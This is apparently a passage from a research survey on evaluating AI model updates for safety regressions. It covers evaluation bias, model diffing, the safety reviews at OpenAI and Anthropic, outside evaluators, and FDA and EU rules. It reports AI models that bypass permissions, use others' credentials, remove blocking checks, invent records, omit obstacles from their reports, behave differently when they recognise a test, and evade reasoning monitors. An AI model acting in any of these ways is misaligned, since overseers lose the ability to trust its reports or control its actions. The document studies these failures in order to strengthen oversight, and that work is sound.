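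A real network has far too many combinations of weights to test individually, so the researchers calculate the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. For example, if an input is 5 and its weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the result must lie between 4 and 6. For each test example, they take the lowest possible score for the right answer and the highest possible score for every wrong one. If the right answer still scores highest, every model in the box gets that example right. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally. An optimisation procedure searches for a large box that meets the limit, since a larger box leaves more room for learning.

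The guarantee holds for any number of updates as long as the weights stay inside the box, so the certified property avoids the 63% problem. But if the developer wants to protect a second task, the weights must stay where the two boxes overlap, which leaves less room for further learning.

The researchers tried the method on small models. One was a network with two convolutional layers that learned handwritten digits a pair at a time. For colour photographs, they used a larger network, ResNet18, but kept most of it fixed after the first task. For text, they used language models from OpenAI, Mistral and others to turn each passage into a list of numbers. They left the weights of those models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the numbers to detect hate speech or sentiment. The classifiers learned the new datasets, sometimes slightly less well than without the restriction, and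 kept a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the original one.

Larger models are difficult because the calculated ranges become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, which may leave the early layers almost no room to change. The property must also be a numerical score that a computer can calculate for every model in the box. Accuracy at detecting hate speech is such a score, but it is much harder to define one for whether a long conversation has encouraged someone's delusions.

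The proof also covers only the chosen measure on the kind of data used to calculate it. An average error of 5% could include every example from one small group of users. The limit needs a statistical correction because the developer has a finite number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality turns a 5% limit on the sample into a limit of about 8.9% on all data of that kind. Reducing the correction to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million examples.

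### Tests unlike real use

More trials reduce uncertainty only about the behaviours and conditions they cover. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy, so repeating them wouldn't have revealed the problem. Extra trials also can't distinguish between two updates that always produce identical evidence.

Combining many tests into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of a model's behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. The overall score didn't change, although two of the seven clearly did.

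A single setting can make an even larger difference. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. Some of the training answers contained subtle but harmful errors. The table compares each copy with one trained only on correct answers. The first two rows give the percentage-point change in how often the model declined resources or influence it didn't need. The last two give the share of new medical questions that it answered harmfully.

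| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined influence, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Declined influence, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

A developer who tested the 75% model only with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong, and a larger test of the same kind would have confirmed this more precisely. A customer who then switched reasoning off to save money would have been using a much less safe model. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off in the middle, reduced the model's shift from about 21 points to 5. The reasoning didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions, since it was about as well aligned as the answers.

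Kaplan suggests several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. The study covers only two small models, one of which can't reason in this way, so the effect may differ in larger models. Testing a candidate both with and without reasoning is still a precaution that takes little effort.

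### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Kaplan, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model for this reason. But a model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. According to Kaplan's summary of *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that can vary independently.

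Developers can measure how often a model recognises a test by asking it whether a conversation is a test, or by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring this in frontier models. Kaplan used the second method on Qwen3.5-9B. The original model and the medical versions mentioned a test on 11% to 15% of questions, compared with 34% for a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, the rate rose to 75%, although the model's other behaviour didn't measurably change. These figures are rough, because Kaplan chose the search terms after seeing the data and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

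The jump to 34% matters because it shows that an update can change how often a model recognises tests. This can bias a comparison between two versions. Let *s* be the share of test questions that a model recognises, and suppose it always behaves safely on those. If *u* is its failure rate on the rest, the test will measure

(1 − *s*) × *u*

Suppose the old version recognises 10% of the questions as tests and passes all of those, but fails 2% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 1.8%. The candidate also passes every question it recognises and fails 4% of the rest, but it recognises 60%, so its measured rate is 1.6%. The candidate looks slightly safer, although it would fail twice as often in real use if it never mistook a real request for a test. Extra trials would make the measured rates more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. If the candidate recognised fewer tests than the old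 version, the bias would favour the old version and could make a good update look harmful.

Kaplan's own experiment showed no sign of this bias. Two judge models rated the questions as very test-like, with an average score of 6 out of 7, but the shifts were no smaller on the most test-like questions about influence than on the others. Kaplan couldn't rule the bias out, though, and a more capable model might behave differently.

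A developer can reduce the bias by using tasks that resemble real requests and by reporting how often each version recognises a test. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Someone with access to the internals of both versions could make the comparison fairer by applying such an adjustment to each, if it works equally well on both.

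### Looking for unexpected changes

Model diffing is the search for differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for, and is meant to help find harms that nobody thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches. In one, a language model describes the differences in plain words. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. An improved version of the first approach did about as well as the second and usually found more abstract differences in behaviour. This is encouraging for outside evaluators, who often can't see a model's internals.

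*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for changes too slight to appear in a model's answers. It runs the model from before and after an update on the same ordinary text, compares the scores each version gives to every possible next token, and collects the tokens whose scores rose most consistently. For example, an update might raise the probability of "goblin" from one in a million to five in a million across thousands of unrelated sentences. The model would still hardly ever write the word, but the comparison would show the increase. In tests on models with hidden training objectives, the method found the objective in harder cases where an earlier method had failed. It could also separate the effects of fine-tuning on two different topics.

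Other tools compare internal activity directly. A crosscoder learns a shared set of features for two models, and any feature that only one of them uses may point to a difference in behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the technique to models with different internal layouts, which could help in checking a new model against its predecessor. The paper also cites studies from 2025 that used model diffing to investigate why narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned.

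Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, track how far a model's internal activity has moved in directions associated with particular traits. Kaplan used a related tool on the medical versions of Qwen. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way towards its value in the fully harmful version, although the model's answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But training on correct medical advice had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then did, without making the model's behaviour less aligned. Repeating the training with a different random starting point could also change some readings by about 20% of the full shift. A large internal change therefore doesn't prove that an update is harmful, and a developer needs to compare it with the change caused by a similar but harmless update.

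A broad search also produces false alarms. If a developer compares how often two identical models use each of 10,000 words and flags every difference significant at the 5% level, they will flag about 500 words by chance. They then have to decide which differences could matter and test those again on fresh data, with enough trials to detect a change of the size they care about.

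## Safety reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

Tests can show that a candidate model has changed, but the developer also has to decide which changes will stop an update, who can stop it, and what happens to anything a rejected model has already produced. OpenAI has described much of its review process since its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

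### What researchers propose

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* names several controls for systems that keep updating themselves: limits on what an update may change, independent verification and approval, a record of each update's origin, and a means of recovery. In simplified form, its model of one round of improvement is

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₙ, *Δ*)

where *S*ₙ is the system's lasting state (its weights, memories and skills), *Δ* is the selected update, and *F* is the step that makes the update permanent. Nothing in the equation requires *Δ* to be safe. The limits therefore have to restrict which updates the system can propose, and verification has to come before *F*. For example, a developer might let an agent write new skills but never edit the tests that decide which skills it keeps.

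The survey gives the example of a programming agent that gets around a permission, earns a high score for the task and saves the trick as a skill. A model trained on the agent's later work may also learn the shortcut, and deleting the skill would then no longer be enough to remove it.

To catch such a case, a developer has to examine more than the latest update. The survey also recommends examining the system's current state, how it has changed over many updates, and the models and agents that descend from it. Descendants that share a fault may have inherited it, or the same flawed reward may have produced it in each one separately. To tell which happened, the developer needs records of what each model received and separate tests of each descendant.

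*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing the decision to release an agent on how it did its work as well as on its results. An agent that finishes a task by borrowing a colleague's password would score well on a test of results. Counting the rules it broke would reveal the problem, as long as the agent's records are complete.

### Tests built from past failures

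When OpenAI finds a new kind of failure in a model, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to test for it and runs them on later models to see whether it has returned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several such tests for its GPT-6.2 models. They check whether an agent gets around an explicit refusal, hides an obstacle that prevented it from finishing a task, takes destructive actions, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents.

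OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a large amount of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave that its tests don't yet cover. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. If a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and adds a test. OpenAI gives no rates for these failures, and an auditor's success rate wouldn't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

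OpenAI also compares models by having each one continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed. For tasks that involve tools, a second language model imitates the tools' responses, using a saved copy of the project's files and the original record. This lets OpenAI compare an old and a new version even when they take different actions. If the imitated responses are inconsistent, the model being tested may notice that the situation is artificial.

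In one OpenAI study, some models often tried to work out what they were being tested for. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so these tests may be more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating how often either will fail in use.

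### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model. Before and during internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

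The check before internal use is especially important for transfer. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can give a model in internal use access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and OpenAI's own infrastructure. The model could then write code or training data for its successors, even if no customer ever uses it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

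OpenAI can also stop a model earlier. During reinforcement learning, it tracks across training steps how often its software flags misaligned behaviour. It uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as those already used in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, because new complexity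 emerges at each level of capability. By November, IT之家 reported, OpenAI was introducing a safety-case process that required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. OpenAI accepted that this would slow its releases.

Some of the September guidelines concern the evidence used in safety reviews. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI recommends that agents and people check training datasets, that graders penalise attempts to exploit a test, and that developers store agents' records where nobody can alter them. OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, since training could then teach the model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set specific thresholds for blocking. The Indian Express gives no figures for these thresholds, and without figures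 an outsider can't judge how strict the rule is.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's other stages have their own checks. But a company can change a model by distilling it, merging it or adding another model's weight difference, and none of these requires a frontier reinforcement learning run. If the company needs a safety case only before such a run, it could make these smaller updates without a safety case.

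### Who makes the decision

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also do so during development, even if it plans no release. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so some of this may change.

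This arrangement separates advice from approval, but only partly meets the researchers' demand for independence. The advisers are company leaders, and the executives who decide are also responsible for revenue. The board committee is less involved with the product, although its members presumably get most of their information from the company.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on evidence including evaluations, outside experts, experience with other deployed models, and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI currently uses it to estimate the probability and severity of harm in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. OpenAI is still at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation. The flattery in the GPT-4o update would not clearly have fallen into any of the three areas, so OpenAI also needs its ordinary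 regression tests to catch such problems.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, because of how the model behaved. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done. OpenAI had earlier gone ahead with GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

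OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, covers both this model and GPT-6.2 Sol. The AI commentator thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its reasoning.

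GPT-6.2 therefore appears to have been worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model already in use, on one of the two problems that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than either model, and the other problem, exceeding its authority, may have mattered more. But the comparisons thezvi quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

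In an example with invented figures, GPT-6 omits an obstacle in 4% of its reports, GPT-6.1 in 15% and GPT-6.2 in 6%. If the company allows at most 8%, it should reject GPT-6.1 and release GPT-6.2. If it allows no increase over the current version, GPT-6, it should reject both. A reader would need all three rates and the rule to judge whether the decision reflected a consistent standard or pressure to release something. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic, and Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut.

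OpenAI also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. According to thezvi, this only partly fixed the problem. Still, it shows that comparing versions can lead a developer to correct a model as well as reject it.

### What happens to a rejected model's descendants

A failed release review keeps a model away from customers, but it doesn't determine whether the company may use the model to build another one. Bloomberg's account doesn't establish whether GPT-6.2 shares a base model with GPT-6.1, or whether OpenAI trained it on any of GPT-6.1's answers. The risk to a successor depends on what the company reuses from the rejected model.

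| What the new model reuses | How the fault could carry over | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, before post-training | Only if the fault, or a tendency towards it, was already there | The failed tests, after the new post-training |
| The post-trained weights | Directly | Whether further training removed the fault or only hid it under ordinary prompts |
| The rejected model's answers | Through their content, or through hidden signals if the two models share a base | A control student trained on an earlier model's answers |
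| Its training tasks and rewards | By teaching the same fault again | Which behaviour the rewards favoured |
| Code or research results it produced | By making later tests or experiments unreliable | Important results, using code it didn't write |

The company could reasonably reuse the base model if the fault came from post-training. A tendency to exceed permissions could easily arise there, for instance if the reward for finishing tasks outweighs any penalty for breaking rules. Throwing away the base model would then waste the most expensive part of the work. But the company should first test its explanation, for example by post-training a small copy without the suspect reward.

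OpenAI recognises the risk in the last row. In a passage of the GPT-6.2 card quoted by thezvi, it warns that a model could alter evaluation code or results, generate unsuitable training data, or mislead researchers about experiments. If such work passed automated checks and human review, it could compromise the safety measures used for future models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the risk now applies to a model good enough at AI research to be widely used for it.

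A model that fails a release review may already have been in internal use for weeks. If it failed because it takes actions it isn't authorized to take, the company should immediately reconsider using it internally, since employees may have given it more access than any customer could. As with the GPT-5.1 goblins, the company should separately decide whether to let the model keep writing training data or grading other models.

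### When to require a new review

OpenAI has proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it would set these levels using perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

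perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better.

Perplexity tracks general progress without depending on any one set of exam questions. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

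A capability threshold would also miss most of the faults this report covers. A model can start to flatter its users, or stop refusing harmful requests after a merge, without predicting text any better. OpenAI designed its proposal to slow the arrival of models too powerful to control, not to catch these faults. A developer would still need a short set of regression tests for every update, and a fuller review when the update uses a new teacher model or changes a reward.

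The proposal also does not say how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants common standards because without them, a company that takes more precautions can fall behind. It cites its own suspension of training and evaluation for its most capable models, which it began without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. The claim that it put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage comes from OpenAI itself.

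### Reviews that delay safety fixes

A slow review can also hold up an update that would make a model safer. While a company checks a repair, people continue to use the faulty version. Whether to wait depends partly on how much damage a bad repair could do. If speed is the only cost of review, waiting is worthwhile when

*h* × *d* < *c* × *q* × *H* × *L*

Here *h* is the number of unsafe replies the repair would prevent each day, *d* is the length of the review in days, *q* is the chance that the repair introduces a new fault, *c* is the chance that the review catches that fault, *H* is the number of unsafe replies the fault would cause each day, and *L* is the number of days it would last.

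Suppose the repair would prevent 100 unsafe replies a day and the review takes three days, so waiting allows 300 unsafe replies. If the repair has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 unsafe replies a day for two weeks, and the review would catch 80% of such faults, the review prevents 560 unsafe replies on average, so the company should review first. If the chance of a new fault is only 1%, the review prevents 112 on average, and the company should release the repair before reviewing it.

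This is a reason to treat fixes differently according to how much they change. Rolling back to a version that has been in use for months carries little risk of surprises, so it shouldn't have to wait for a full review. Changing a system prompt is nearly as easy to reverse, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's on the night it responded to complaints about the model. Retraining a model to refuse more requests is riskier, since such repairs have made some models refuse harmless requests or perform worse overall. The developer could release this kind of repair to a small group while the review continues.

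The effect of a pause also depends on which work it stops. OpenAI suspended evaluation as well as training, which could have delayed tests that safety researchers needed, although OpenAI used the time to work on safety and security. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic said was unrelated to any safety incidents. Such a delay leaves engineers free to repair the models already in use.

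### Outside evaluators

Most of what is known about these reviews comes from the companies. Outsiders also test some models before release, and their results can differ from the company's. By thezvi's reading, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others. These evaluators measured what the model could do, which doesn't establish whether it stays within its permissions.

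Anthropic was the first to promise that independent evaluators would work inside the company with employee-like access. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes these agreements.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
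| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second study of monitoring is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

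ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of the access, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with the people responsible. With this access, a reviewer can test some of the company's claims directly. Transluce, for example, could find that no test covers a failure OpenAI has already seen in use.

Apollo will examine four claims in the safety case: that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim is only as strong as the fourth, because monitors can miss attempts. If monitors catch each attempt with probability *d* and find none in *n* tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts is about 3/(*d* × *n*). With 100,000 tasks, this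 is 0.003% if monitors catch every attempt and 0.03% if they catch one in ten. If they can't catch any, finding no attempts is no evidence that there were none. It is important for Apollo to estimate *d* because GPT-6.2 Astra showed an improved ability to evade monitoring in some tests.

The agreements fall well short of the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees,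 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules on publication are more favourable to the evaluators in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired nonetheless argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to conceal things. They know the company well but are in dispute with it.

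The larger gap for checking updates is that none of the four will examine whether OpenAI follows its own review procedures. METR asked to study internal incidents, but OpenAI didn't include this in the first phase. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. That study could show whether a result like GPT-6.1's leads to rejection under a set rule or through a judgment made at the time.

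METR faulted Anthropic's risk report in an earlier study at the company. This suggests that people with inside access can notice gaps in a company's account that others would miss. But the study was about the pace of research, so it doesn't confirm that any particular Claude model passed an adequate safety review.

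## Legal rules on changed models

The reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic are largely voluntary. In some fields, though, the law requires a new review when a developer makes large enough changes to an AI system, and regulators have to decide where to set the threshold. Developers may leave known faults in place for months if every small update needs approval, but a system can end up very different from the version that passed if too few updates need it. The United States has detailed rules on this for medical devices. The European Union has a similar but vaguer rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

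### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. It judges a device at one point in time and expects the device to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

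This suits AI software badly, because manufacturers want to retrain it as they collect more data. In 2019, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, a description of future changes that a manufacturer submits along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

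The plan first describes each change and how the device should perform afterwards. A protocol then explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets in advance the results the new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized.

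### Changes inside and outside a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays so a radiologist can read the urgent images first. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on new images to raise its sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes that it flags. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the plan calls for a rise from 85% to 90%. If the retrained model reaches 90% when tested as the protocol requires, the manufacturer can update the labelling, record the change and release the new version.

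Suppose that the manufacturer also uses the images to train the model to detect a collapsed lung. This needs a new submission even if the model does it just as accurately, because the plan didn't include it. The FDA's other examples include these:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original device's | A claim to predict that a patient will become unstable, before it happens |
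| Skin-lesion software | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows that a planned change can fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer tested it. Without this rule, a manufacturer whose new model failed the agreed test could look for an easier one.

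In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer compares the new version's sensitivity with the original device's, which guards against a gradual decline over several updates.

### A real update under a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version used only CT scans. The second adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When that information is missing, the system falls back on the first version.

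The researchers, who include staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA, tested both versions on the 300 patients from the original study. The new version had to meet the same minimum standards as the old one: a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 80%. It also had to pass a test showing that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version.

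It passed easily, with sensitivity rising from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. That is three more correct answers among the 83 patients with the disease and three more among the 217 without it. Gains this small could be due to chance, but the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points, so a large loss is unlikely.

The test was stronger than many of the checks on language models because it required both a minimum level of performance and a comparison between versions. But its 10-point margin was generous, since a loss that large would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. A test that only requires the new version to be no worse than the old one allows a weakness like this to continue. Reusing the same 300 patients for many later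 versions would also weaken the test.

### How often manufacturers use plans

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those 43 plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), for a different sample that covers only 2024.

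These figures don't show whether plans make devices safer, and the FDA's records of harm may not be able to either. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 reported events involving AI devices, which concluded that the FDA's monitoring system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so manufacturers don't have to report it.

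### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current user.

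According to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a change to an AI system counts as substantial if it may affect the system's compliance with the Act or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the original conformity assessment.

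This resembles the FDA's approach, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. A recruitment company might write only that it will retrain its model every month on new applications. That gives an assessor nothing to check, unlike a promise to keep the error rate for each age group within 1 point of the original. For many high-risk uses outside medicine, the provider carries out the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews every plan it authorises. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's plan.

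A company that modifies someone else's system can become legally responsible for it if the modification makes the system high-risk, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). An employer might do this by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems and agents are particularly hard to classify because their intended purpose is less clear.

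These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet, because a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product laws, such as those on medical devices.

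### Turning the rules into decisions

Neither the American nor the European rules specify which measurements should trigger a rollback or how large a decline is acceptable. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to help manufacturers make these decisions. Each time new data arrives, the software retrains the model and approves the new version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. A separate alarm signals when the version already in use is at risk.

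The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One candidate had a sensitivity of 70.2%, above the hard minimum of 66% for that check. But it was 2.1 points below the reference version, more than the permitted loss of 1.5 points, so AEGIS sent it for clinical review. In another trial, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data. The candidate's sensitivity fell to 42.8% and AEGIS rejected it, but the version in use also failed on the same data, which set off the alarm. In that situation, rejecting the update doesn't protect patients, because the hospital has no safe version to keep using.

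The researchers designed these scenarios to produce each kind of decision and chose the limits for illustration. The trials therefore show that the software follows its rules, but a manufacturer would still have to justify the limits for its own device.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, further training by the company that made the model doesn't create a new model, so the company's existing duties continue. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

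Computing power is easy to measure, but it's a poor guide to whether a change has made a model less safe. Wang and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with only 100 training examples, and adding a weight difference requires almost no training, so neither change would come close to the threshold.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that its explanation has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

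The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and the developer must not know of any difference likely to increase the risk. This avoids repeating expensive assessments for minor variants. But it offers little protection against a hidden safety regression, because the developer doesn't know about the regression and capability tests may not reveal it.

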